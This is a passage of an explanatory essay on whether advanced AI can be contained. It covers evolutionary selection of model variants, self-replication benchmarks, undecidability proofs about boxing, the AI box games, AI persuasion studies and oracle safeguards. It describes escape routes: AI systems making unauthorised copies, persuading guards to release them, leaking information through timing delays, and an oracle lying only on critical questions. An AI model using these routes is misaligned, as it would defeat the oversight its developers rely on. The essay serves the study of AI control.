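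In a further essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replied that breeders judged dogs by outward behavior for thousands of years without knowing genetics. He also thinks the precautionary principle is biased against new technology, because it counts the harm a technology might do and ignores the harm of going without it. He blames the principle for the opposition to nuclear energy that led people to burn more fossil fuel and die of the pollution. But he allows that a risk of irreversible catastrophe might justify a special rule, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

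Dog breeders judged dogs well enough by their outward behavior, but their mistakes were limited to one bad dog and perhaps a bad litter. A company that misjudges an AI model may supply the same fault to millions of customers in a week.

The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues think AI systems that can deceive people could gain leverage over them, and so new chances to replicate. Boudry answers that deception in biology always serves something whose future depends on it, such as the genes of a moth with false eyes on its wings. A deployed language model's future does not depend on whether it fools the person it is answering, so he sees only the appearance of deception, learned from human writing. But developers may use people's ratings to train the next version, and people may rate a pleasant but misleading answer highly. Training can then reinforce misleading answers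 even though the model has no interest of its own in giving them.

### What testing achieves, and when it fails

Much depends on who does the copying. Suppose a company makes 1,000 variants of a model, and 100 of them have a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to leak passwords. Its tests catch 90 of the flawed variants and reject none of the sound ones. The company deletes those 90, leaving 910 variants, 10 of them flawed. One round of testing has cut the share of flawed variants from 10 percent to about 1.1 percent.

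The share of flawed variants stays at that level as long as the company controls copying. If the company picks one survivor at random to sell, the chance that it is flawed is 1 in 91, compared with 1 in 10 without the tests. That is a real improvement, but every customer will get a copy of the same variant, so a flawed pick would reach all of them. The odds are also worse if the flaw makes a model look better. Suppose that 5 of the 10 highest scorers are flawed, because models that are careless with passwords finish tasks faster. A company that picks from those 10 at random has an even chance of selling a flawed model.

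Now suppose that copying stops going through the company. The 900 sound variants stay as they are, and the flawed ones double in every round:

| Round | Flawed | Sound | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 900 | 1% |
| 3 | 80 | 900 | 8% |
| 6 | 640 | 900 | 42% |
| 7 | 1,280 | 900 | 59% |

The flawed variants are the majority after seven rounds. The first test caught 90 percent of the initial flawed variants, but this delayed the outcome by only three rounds. Without the test, the company would have started with 100 flawed variants, and they would have outnumbered the sound ones after four rounds.

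Testing in every round works much better, at least if each test has a fresh chance of finding the flaw. If the tests catch a share c of the flawed variants each time, the number left after n rounds is:

10 × (2 × (1 − c))ⁿ

When c is 0.9, the 10 flawed variants double to 20 and the tests remove 18, so the problem soon disappears. When c is 0.5, the number of flawed variants stays at 10. Below 0.5 it grows, and at 0.3 the flawed variants outnumber the sound ones after 14 rounds. A mediocre test can therefore control a growing population if people keep applying it and it catches more than half of the flawed variants.

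But the 10 survivors may have passed the first test because of a trait the test cannot detect, and their copies would inherit it. Repeating the same test would catch almost none of them, and they would again be the majority after seven rounds. This is the antibiotic problem that Müller and colleagues describe. The company would need a different test or a way to stop the copying.

The calculation is the same whether the flawed variants copy themselves or people copy them because the variants are faster. Boudry would call the second case domestication, and he'd be right by the reproduction test, but the outcome is no better. Human control over copying helps only if the people copying the variants can detect the flaw and care about it. The main advantage of human control is that people can change their minds and stop, while a program that copies itself has to be found and removed.

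### Who decides what gets copied today?

Company staff still choose which version of a hosted model to release, how many copies to run and when to retire it. They may not keep that role for long, according to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes him as writing that AI systems could become able to design, build and train more capable successors on their own. Each version of Anthropic's model Claude might then come from the one before it, "without human involvement".

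Such a system would no longer be domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense, because people would no longer control its reproduction. It might not be subject to blind natural selection either. Boudry and Friederich think it plausible that intelligent systems would plan their own evolution by explicit criteria. That would avoid Hendrycks's problem, but people would then be relying on the criteria of a system they no longer select. Staff who still formally approved each release would have only weak control if they could not understand the work or had no realistic alternative to approving it.

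Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model decides how it is used. If companies keep their best models hosted, defenders have some advantage, since they can use stronger models than most attackers can download. But that lead has little bearing on whether open-weight models could go feral, because a program only needs to be good enough to copy itself, not better than every rival. The lead may also stay the same while both kinds of model improve, in which case open-weight models will eventually reach any given level of ability.

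Several evaluations have tested whether AI agents can copy themselves. One of them, RepliBench, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides the job into parts. An agent has to obtain its weights, get computing power, pay for it, and keep the copy running. In 2025, the best models succeeded at many of these parts but not all. They did well with clearly defined online services, but failed identity checks like those banks use and had trouble setting up copies that would keep running reliably. AISI concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat but were improving quickly.

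*SOCK* (2025), another benchmark, uses a stricter definition of self-replication, under which an agent must be able to create a working copy of itself persistently and in different computing environments. The benchmark therefore grades copying and persistence separately. A copy that stops running for good when the computer restarts is a much smaller problem than one that starts again.

AI systems succeeded more fully in other experiments. Müller and colleagues cite one from 2025 in which AI systems replicated themselves without step-by-step instructions, and one from 2026 in which they exploited weaknesses in other computers to make unauthorised copies. It is therefore out of date to claim that AI systems cannot copy themselves. These results are compatible with AISI's, because copying files to a prepared test machine is much easier than finding, paying for and keeping a computer in the outside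 world. The weights of the largest models also take up a lot of storage and need expensive processors, which makes their copies easier to notice.

None of these evaluations measured evolution, because an exact copy of a model has nothing new for selection to act on. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to PNAS, Rana and Singh (2026) propose looking for a complete evolutionary loop by checking whether a system can create new instances of itself, changes persist from one instance to the next, something generates variation, some variants do better than others, and the system has access to outside tools or computers.

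The bank's overnight repair agent could come close. If it keeps notes between jobs and may rewrite its own instructions, its changes persist and its versions vary. The engineers select among those versions by keeping whichever fixes the most faults. The agent already has a command line, and would lack only the ability to start new instances of itself without asking. The bank can easily prevent this by requiring an engineer to approve each new instance. Rana and Singh also want developers to record each system's lineage, so the bank could find every descendant of a version that turned out to be faulty.

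An AI agent that escaped would be feral, not wild. A reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs still behave much like domestic dogs, because they inherit the traits breeders selected in their ancestors. By the same reasoning, the first agents to escape might keep much of the restraint they got from post-training. That restraint would be unreliable, because someone could train it out before releasing the agents, and versions that lost it later might spread faster.

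### Could people and AI become one evolutionary unit?

These writers all treat people and AI as separate populations, one of which may control the other's reproduction. The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argue instead that the two could evolve together and one day function as a single "evolutionary individual", according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*. The precedent is the ancient union of two microbes that gave rise to complex cells. One lived inside the other, and over time neither could reproduce alone.

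Rainey (2023) explains in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that selection can act on a human and an AI as a unit only if children inherit the relationship between them. Children already inherit their parents' genes, but parents would also have to pass on their AI, which they could do by copying its algorithms to a device for the child. If families with a more useful assistant then had more surviving children, both their genes and the assistant's software would become more common.

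Commercial models don't currently meet this requirement. A hosted model may last a few years before the company withdraws it, while a human generation takes 25 or 30, and a subscriber can't leave the model's weights to a child. An open-weight model could in principle stay in a family that long, but people would have little reason to keep one when better models were available. The Max Planck Institute itself calls the idea speculative.

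Selection on such human-AI pairs need not favour what people value. *Cognition spaces* (2026) raises the possibility that the pressures become increasingly opaque to human values. An assistant that encouraged its owner to have many children and copy it to each of them would spread, even if it made the family no happier. The reproduction test would also no longer give a clear answer, because parents would decide whether to copy an assistant that had influenced their decision to have children.

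## Has confinement been proved impossible?

Testing can make harmful behavior rarer, but a model that passes every test may still do harm later. Several researchers have tried to prove that no method could fully guarantee that a model is harmless, and some conclude that nobody could confine a sufficiently capable AI. The best-known attempt is a 2021 paper by Alfonseca and colleagues, which applies a theorem about ordinary computer programs to superintelligence. The theorem is sound, but its relevance to boxing an AI depends on an unusual definition of "containable".

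### The halting problem

Some computer programs eventually stop and others run forever, and it can be hard to tell which a program will do, even if it is short. For example, a program could go through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, check whether each is the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one that is not. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that no such number exists. Nobody has proved or disproved it, so nobody knows whether the program would stop. Running the program would settle the question only if it stopped, because however long it had run, it might still stop later.

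The halting problem is to find one method that can determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists. Suppose somebody had written a perfect checker called Halt. A programmer could then use it to write another program, Contrary, which reads the text of any program and uses Halt to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. Contrary runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore runs forever if Halt predicts that it will stop, and stops if Halt predicts that it will run forever. Halt is wrong either way, so it was not a perfect checker.

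Mathematicians call such a problem undecidable, which means no single method gives the right yes-or-no answer in every case. Many individual cases are still easy. For example, a program that prints one word and does nothing else will clearly stop.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on a program's behavior, provided that some programs have it and others don't. For example, no method can tell, for every program, whether it accepts exactly one password. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as how many lines it has, which can be answered by counting.

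### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues describe a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes in D, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to the result. They define two functions:

- Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans, and FALSE if it would not.
- Control(R, D) calls Harm, then blocks the run if the result is TRUE and allows it if the result is FALSE.

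Control can only be as good as Harm, so they set out to show that a perfect Harm cannot exist. They construct a third program, HaltHarm(T, I), with two instructions. The first runs some program T on an input I. The second runs HarmHumans, a program that harms people and takes a finite time to do it. The proof has four steps:

1. T only calculates, so it cannot harm anyone. HaltHarm therefore harms people only if it reaches its second instruction.
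2. It reaches the second instruction if T stops on I, and never reaches it otherwise.
3. Harm, applied to HaltHarm with T and I as the input, would therefore return TRUE exactly when T stops on I.
4. A perfect Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so there is no perfect Harm.

If T is the Goldbach program, for instance, HaltHarm is dangerous only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. A perfect Harm would therefore have to settle the conjecture, which mathematicians have been unable to do for almost 300 years.

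So far the proof covers all possible programs. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that R can simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. They say R must be able to do this because R and the world are arbitrarily complex. They also require D to include every input that such a computer could run, and R's programming language to contain at least one operation that harms humans. A superintelligence would then be at least as varied as the set of all programs. They conclude that the containment problem is incomputable, meaning that no single algorithm can solve every case of it.

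The theorem assumes that the machine has at least one harmful operation available. This matters because a machine that can run any program is still harmless if nothing it runs can affect anybody. For that machine, a checker that always prints FALSE would never be wrong. The purpose of a box is to remove the harmful operations. Engineers may fail to find them all, but the theorem doesn't address whether they will.

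### What "containable" means in the proof

Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy prevents it from acting when there is reason to predict harm, "and allows it otherwise". A version of Control that blocks every run would be easy to write and would stop every harmful run. It fails the definition only because it also blocks harmless runs.

The theorem therefore rules out a filter that stops every harmful run, allows every harmless one and always reaches a decision. A filter that never lets harm through must block infinitely many harmless runs. If it blocked only finitely many, somebody could list them as exceptions and the filter would be perfect.

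None of this shows that a box can't hold a superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues begin by supposing that people can already contain one perfectly and test it inside, then ask whether the tests could show that it is safe to let out. Harm, their program for checking whether the machine would harm people, would itself have to simulate the machine without affecting the outside world. The theorem is therefore mainly about deciding whether to open the box. In the abstract of a 2016 draft, they called "such containment" impossible in principle. The published version has "total containment", which is closer to what they proved.

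Guards also don't have to predict everything a program will ever do. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) distinguishes static analysis, which accepts or rejects a program before it runs, from execution monitoring, which follows a program as it runs and intervenes when it is about to break a rule. One example is a rule against writing to the part of a hard disk that starts the computer. No static analysis can tell for every program whether it will ever do this. A monitor only has to check the program's next action, so it can still enforce the rule by blocking each forbidden write.

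A monitor does need a rule about events it can detect, such as "do not write to this part of the disk," rather than one like "do not harm humans." Rules against leaking information are also difficult because, as Hamlen and colleagues define them, they concern all of a program's possible runs, and a monitor observes only one. For example, in a covert channel of the kind Lampson described, a pause in a program's activity carries a message only if the program would have paused differently with a different secret.

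### A time limit, and why the outside world spoils it

Undecidability also depends on there being no time limit. Suppose a program receives nothing from outside after it starts, and its one harmful instruction is known. Running a simulated copy for a million steps will show whether the program does harm within that many steps.

HaltHarm with the Goldbach program is a good example. Mathematicians have tested every even number up to 4 × 10^18 without finding an exception to the conjecture, so the program would do no harm during its first 10^18 tests. Nobody knows whether it would ever do harm if left running, but a keeper who switches the machine off after 10^18 tests can be sure it won't.

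Real computers also have finite memory. A closed program on such a computer must either stop or return to a state it has been in before, after which it repeats itself forever. In principle, somebody could therefore decide whether it halts by waiting to see which happens. But a computer with just 300 bits of memory has about 10^90 possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so waiting is generally impractical.

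An AI agent takes in new information as it works, so it is not a closed program. If it reads one bit from outside at each of 100 steps, it has 2^100 possible runs. A checker that tried a billion runs every second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

Harm also usually happens outside the program rather than in one of its instructions. If the bank's agent installs a faulty repair, it may finish its work months before a thief finds the fault and customers lose money. To predict that loss, a checker would have to simulate the bank, its customers and the thief as well as the agent. Limiting how long a machine can act doesn't limit the consequences of anything it has already sent out.

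### Can people verify a particular program?

Newspapers reported the 2021 paper as proof that nobody could control a superintelligent AI. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge published a reply that February. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the mathematics, which it traces back to Rice, but points out that engineers are interested in particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof, even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, people have proved that a whole operating system's code meets its specification.

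This reply needs a qualification, because a single program that runs whatever program it is given can be as unpredictable as all programs together. The assumption about superintelligence is meant to cover this case. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, and that even a very capable AI would not need to, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. CSER is right that this is possible, but most current agents are built to run arbitrary programs. The bank's agent, for example, has a command line so that it can write and run new programs.

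Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They wrote that verification works only for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty could not be restricted in this way. This is an argument that a verifiable superintelligence would be less useful, not that it would be impossible. CSER regards the unintended consequences of complex programs as a serious source of risk, and does not claim that advanced AI will be easy to predict.

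Later mathematics has made one of the paper's examples less discouraging. A busy beaver is a program for a very simple computer with n internal states that writes as many symbols as possible before it stops. No algorithm can decide in general which programs are busy beavers, and Alfonseca and colleagues noted that about 40 five-state machines seemed to run forever, although nobody had proved it. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, settled a closely related question by proving that the longest a five-state machine can run before stopping is 47,176,870 steps. They decided whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts and verified the result with the proof-checking program Coq.

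People solved this case completely even though the general problem is undecidable. But the solution was the first new value of its kind in over 40 years, and five-state machines are tiny compared with any AI model. The record-holding six-state machine that Alfonseca and colleagues cite runs for more than 10^36534 steps.

### How much does a small error rate matter?

Alfonseca and colleagues themselves allow for approximate solutions. Checking source code for faults is undecidable too, and programmers have made progress by accepting methods that are sometimes wrong. They write that the theorem means in practice that people must, in the best case, accept an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive". They add that everyone already lives with this kind of uncertainty, since people use their phones every day although nobody can prove that opening an app won't set off a chain of events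 that starts a nuclear war.

They doubt that the same practical confidence would extend to superintelligence, and say that computability theory cannot settle the matter. One reason for doubt is that an error rate is an average. Suppose a checker wrongly approves one harmful program in a million. That rate is excellent if programs arrive at random, but a capable system trying to get past the checker could search for the harmful programs it approves, and so could a criminal with a copy of the checker.

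*The Alignment Trap*, a 2025 preprint, argues that checking whether an AI system is safe is coNP-complete even if people accept some errors. Problems in this class are decidable, but in the worst case every known method for solving them takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Chip designers routinely solve large problems of the same kind because the ones they encounter are seldom the worst cases. Worst-case difficulty therefore doesn't justify the preprint's conclusion that a "safety-critical AI system" is a logical impossibility.

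### Machines that always stop

If the trouble comes from programs that may never stop, one remedy is to build AI that always stops. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) assume there is a "judge", a program that decides from an AI model's input and output whether the output is acceptable. They use Rice's theorem to show that no method can tell, for every possible model, whether the judge would accept all of its outputs.

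The paper then considers ordinary neural networks, which perform a fixed amount of arithmetic for each answer and so always finish. If the input has a fixed length of L bits, a checker could try all 2^L inputs and apply the judge to each output. The problem is therefore decidable, but the check would be hopelessly slow, since an input of 100 characters can take more than 10^240 forms. The paper's more practical proposal is to apply the judge to each answer as the network produces it and replace any rejected answer with a harmless stock reply. The combined system then always satisfies the judge, whatever the network does.

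The proof is simple and correct, and it works because the judge is a kind of monitor. But it assumes that somebody can write the judge, which is the hard part, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge. The bank would need a judge that recognises a sabotaged repair, and if it had one, it would already have solved most of its problem.

Their earlier preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), explains why agents are harder. An agent runs a model in a loop, which may never end even though each answer takes finite time. The judge also examines one answer at a time, so it could approve ten small edits that are each harmless but together open a security hole. The proposed remedy is a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps, with few enough final states (about 32) for specialists to examine each one.

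Knowing that a program will always stop is not enough to decide whether it is safe. A program could read a number n, run T for n steps, and do harm only if T has stopped by then. It finishes for every n, but deciding whether any n makes it do harm means deciding whether T ever stops, which is the halting problem. The method therefore needs a limit on the input as well as on the running time. Even with both limits, it only makes the question of safety answerable, and the answer may be that the system is unsafe.

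### Machines that rewrite themselves

Two papers make broader claims. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) use Turing's theorem and related work by the logician Kurt Gödel to argue that nobody can predict in general how a sufficiently expressive AI will behave. They presume that general intelligence requires such a system. In a June preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) defines AGI as a system that can run any program and rewrite itself without restriction.

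Gumbau Mezquita accepts that somebody could in principle check a single, fixed, finite system, as Melo and colleagues propose, although the check may take too much computation to be practical. Chess is finite too, but nobody can search its roughly 10^44 positions. He cites a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which implies that no method can certify a property across all possible finite systems. He thinks AGI needs a guarantee that covers all of them, because it might turn itself into any of them. The theorem is well established, but the need for such a guarantee is an assumption, since a bank that runs a model on one computer in its basement needs a guarantee only about that computer.

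His main new claim is that no algorithm can take a system known to be safe now and determine whether it will still be safe after it next changes itself. His theorem does not support this. In his example, a system counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the change leaves it able to answer at most one input. Every safe system therefore becomes unsafe, and anyone who knows the system is safe now can predict this without any calculation. The theorem holds in the example only because it also covers systems whose present safety is unknown.

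A narrower version of the claim is true. If a safe system is allowed to replace itself with any program, it could replace itself with HaltHarm, and no method can predict in every case whether the replacement will do harm. Its operators can avoid this by keeping the weights fixed or by holding back each new version until they have checked it. Gumbau Mezquita lists both such pauses and boxing among the available compromises, so his paper does not claim that a box is impossible. He says each compromise gives up some capability, speed or certainty.

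He also argues that using one AGI to supervise another only moves the problem, because the supervisor would need a supervisor, and so on without end. This follows if a supervisor has to understand everything the supervised system might do, but one that only makes sure nothing leaves through the network needs to understand much less.

He also shows that for any finite set of tests, some system passes them all and misbehaves elsewhere. Students who memorise the answers to an exam are an example, as were the Avida programs that reproduced slowly only in Ofria's test environment. The result doesn't show that such systems are common, and Gumbau Mezquita agrees that whether a particular system behaves this way is an empirical question.

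### Is advanced AI uncontrollable?

The widest claim comes from Yampolskiy, who had earlier proposed a protocol for a more secure box. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that people cannot have complete safety and complete control at the same time. He illustrates this with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
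- Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably wants a restroom and drives to a rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym, because exercise would be good for them.

His argument against explicit control is a paradox. An AI given the order "Disobey!" violates it whether it obeys or not. The argument is valid, but it shows only that no person or AI can obey every conceivable order. It has no bearing on an order to stop the car, or on a switch that cuts the power, which works without the AI's obedience.

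He argues against delegated control on the grounds that a superintelligence whose values differed from people's would be in charge of people, however kind it was. This is a reasonable philosophical argument about what control means. He treats the two intermediate kinds of control as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control. He then adds impossibility results from other fields, including Ashby's law, though a wall can satisfy that law by buffering.

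Yampolskiy considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution to the hardest case would also work for easier ones. But even if the hardest case were proved to have no solution, easier cases, such as the models a bank might use, could still have one. He grants that people can fully verify a program that plays tic-tac-toe, and leaves the cases in between to future work. He also accepts that a system that gives up some capability for control could be very beneficial and present only limited risk.

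He rejects partial safety for superintelligence mainly because he thinks no chance of failure is acceptable when humanity's survival is at stake. This is a judgment about risk, which no theorem about computation can establish. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) later surveyed the theorems in *Impossibility Results in AI* and found that some are too specific or rest on unstated assumptions that limit their use. They concluded that the purely deductive theorems rule out a 100 percent guarantee of security, which bank vaults and prisons also lack.

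## Could a box hold a mind cleverer than its guards?

An AI system doesn't need to find a flaw in its sandbox if it can persuade somebody to let it out. Many people who doubt that a box could hold a superintelligence think persuasion would be its easiest way to escape.

### The box games

People kept telling Yudkowsky that sealed hardware would make an advanced AI safe, and that nothing the AI said could make them release it. In 2002 he offered to test this by playing the AI in a text chat of at least two hours. The other player, the gatekeeper, would win $10 by keeping him in the box. Nathan Russell accepted in March and let him out. David McFadzean did the same in July, with $20 at stake.

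Yudkowsky then wrote rules for later games:

- The AI player may lie, threaten and promise within the game, but may not offer or threaten anything in real life.
- The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking someone into typing the words doesn't count.
- The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the agreed time, but may refuse for any reason or none, and may drop out of character.
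- There is one gatekeeper, who has full authority to release the AI and may not consult real friends.
- The AI player decides the result of any test within the game. If the gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player can supply one, and it works.
- Neither player may reveal what they said unless both agree.

Some of these rules make the AI player's job harder than a real AI's, because a real AI could win by a trick. Others make it easier, because a real guard could ask a colleague or take a week to think.

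In the essay *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky describes three more games. People had offered him thousands of dollars if he could talk them into releasing him. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped, because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. These gatekeepers had more money at stake than those in the two earlier games. They also seemed to him curious about the game rather than convinced that no AI could persuade them. Either difference, or chance, could explain the losses.

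Justin Corwin played the AI in 26 games. Bloom and Multicore write in *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference page, that he set no time limit and approached the gatekeepers himself, whereas Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had come to him. They say both men got out many times but not every time, and they give no count for Corwin.

Yudkowsky has never published his transcripts because he didn't want readers to pick out the winning argument and assure themselves that it would not have worked on them. That is a reasonable worry, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from learning why the gatekeepers gave in. One of them may have done so to make people take the danger more seriously, which would not be a reason for the guard of a real machine to give in.

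Three wins in five games is also a small sample. Even if Yudkowsky had picked his opponents at random, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. Players may be more likely to report surprising results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported one win as the AI and one as the gatekeeper in 2013, after an earlier loss as the AI. He still told readers that gatekeepers should win by default and that AI victories were the exception. The gatekeeper he had persuaded later reconsidered and no longer stood by the decision to let the AI out.

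Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They refute the claim that nobody resolved to keep an AI in its box could be persuaded by text to release it, since one counterexample is enough. They can't show how often trained guards would give in.

### How persuasive is AI?

Researchers have since measured AI persuasion on much larger samples. In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues had people debate either GPT-4 or another person online. When GPT-4 had basic information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than the human debaters in 64 percent of the debates where the two differed in persuasiveness. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in the United Kingdom. Conversations full of factual claims changed people's opinions most, and the techniques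 that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) matched AI against people who persuade for a living, which those experiments had not done. Participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI, without being told which, for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated the statement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

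The human persuaders included the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people, and 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still did better than every group. Effects are in points on the 100-point scale, compared with the control group:

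| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They used more facts afterwards, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

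Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of accurate claims. Participants could hardly tell when a partner was giving them false information.

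A box designer could limit how much a system writes and how fast, which might remove most of its measured advantage over skilled people. But the slowed system was still as persuasive as a coached elite debater, and a guard may have no such training.

The effects had also faded when participants rated the same statements again 5 to 10 months later. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. A waiting period before any release might therefore help, though the experiment does not show how much of the effect would wear off in a day or a week.

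### Would a guard give in?

In a final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Their partner was either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

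Giving away a few pence is very different from breaking a rule at work. The donors had no duty to refuse and could feel generous afterwards, while a guard has instructions, a job to lose and a warning that the other party may be an adversary. The experiments also measured averages, and an average shift of 13 points can come from many people changing their minds a little. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that persuasion may work differently when the stakes are higher, and their results don't show how likely a guard would be to open a box.

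In other ways, a guard is an easier target than the participants were. The participants talked for about 15 minutes, while a guard may talk to the same system every day for months. The system also may not need to ask for release if it can make a sabotaged repair look like the others that the bank's engineer approves.

Repeated attempts to persuade a guard can succeed even if each one is very unlikely to work. Suppose a conversation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of persuading a guard to do something forbidden. Over 1,000 conversations, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. If a second guard has to agree and is equally hard to persuade, the chance per attempt falls to one in a million, and over 1,000 attempts to about 0.1 percent. This assumes that the guards judge independently. The second guard adds much less protection if an argument that persuades one usually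 persuades the other, or if the second trusts the first.

Real prisoners seldom talk their way out, although presumably many try. In *The AI Box Experiment*, an online forum discussion started by Byzantine Laser, one participant suggested that this is because prisons have rules, checks and penalties for disloyal staff, and no single guard can decide to release a prisoner. Byzantine Laser proposed giving control of an AI's outside connections to people who have little or no contact with the AI. The box games didn't test anything like this. Yudkowsky listed a committee of gatekeepers as a possible variant, but his rules give one gatekeeper the authority to open the box.

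### Chalmers's leakproof world

Taking away the guard's power to release the system still leaves somebody watching it. Chalmers's objection to a leakproof simulated world, in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), starts from this fact. It runs roughly as follows:

- A world is leakproof only if no information gets out of it.
- Anyone who observes what happens inside is receiving information from it.
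- So nobody can observe a leakproof world.
- An AI that nobody can observe is useless, and its makers can't even find out whether it is intelligent.

A box is useful only if somebody can look into it, but then it can't be leakproof, because people act on what they see. If the inhabitants of a simulated world invented a better engine and engineers outside built it, the inhabitants would have changed the real world without leaving their own. If they also knew that people were watching, they could choose what to show them, so it matters what leaks into the simulation as well as what leaks out.

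The argument is valid, but it doesn't distinguish small leaks from large ones. An observer who learns only whether a test passed receives one bit, which gives the system far less influence than a year of conversation. Other designers accept that some information will leak, and try to limit the amount or remove the system's reason to exploit it.

### Oracles

An oracle is the best-known compromise. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion to his 2012 paper with Sandberg and Bostrom, Armstrong argues that people with opposed values could agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately, but not on what an AI acting freely in the world ought to do. A safe oracle should therefore be much easier to specify.

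He would give the oracle no limbs and as little control as possible over anything with moving parts. He prefers "dumb" precautions to sophisticated ones, because a system might defeat an advanced electronic lock but couldn't break through a wall. That leaves persuasion and bad answers as the main dangers.

Armstrong would test for bad answers by asking only questions that people could answer themselves, given enough time, and then checking a random sample. The keepers must choose the sample after the oracle has answered, so that it can't tell which answers they will check. If they check 1,000 answers and one answer in 100 is false, the chance of missing every false one is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If only one in 10,000 is false, that chance is about 90 percent. Random checks are therefore good at catching an oracle that lies often, but they could easily miss one that lies only on the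 question that matters most.

He also suggests putting the same question to several different oracles that cannot communicate. To deceive their keepers, they would all have to tell the same lie. If there were 100 equally plausible false answers and each oracle picked one independently, three oracles would agree on a particular question only once in 10,000 times. But oracles trained on the same writing may share misconceptions, or choose the same lie because it is the obvious one.

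He has less confidence in bait, such as leaving extra computing power where the oracle could take it against instructions. This might expose an early system, but he considers it nearly useless against a superintelligence, which would recognise the trap. The dependence he warns of could also grow until nobody dared to switch the oracle off, whatever it did.

### Counting the answers

Keepers can limit the oracle's ability to persuade them by limiting what it can express. Twenty yes-or-no answers, for example, can form only 1,048,576 different sequences, so they convey less information than three letters of ordinary computer text. This limit holds however intelligent the oracle is, as long as the box releases each answer at a fixed time. Otherwise, the oracle could also convey information through delays.

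Allowing slightly more detailed answers quickly increases the number of possible sequences. Armstrong considers allowing "undetermined" as a third answer, which raises the number of sequences of 20 answers to 3^20, or about 3.5 billion. He also considers probabilities given to three figures, which allow about 1,000 values for each answer and therefore about 10^60 sequences. He adds that a more detailed answer may save several follow-up questions, so the total need not increase as much as these figures suggest.

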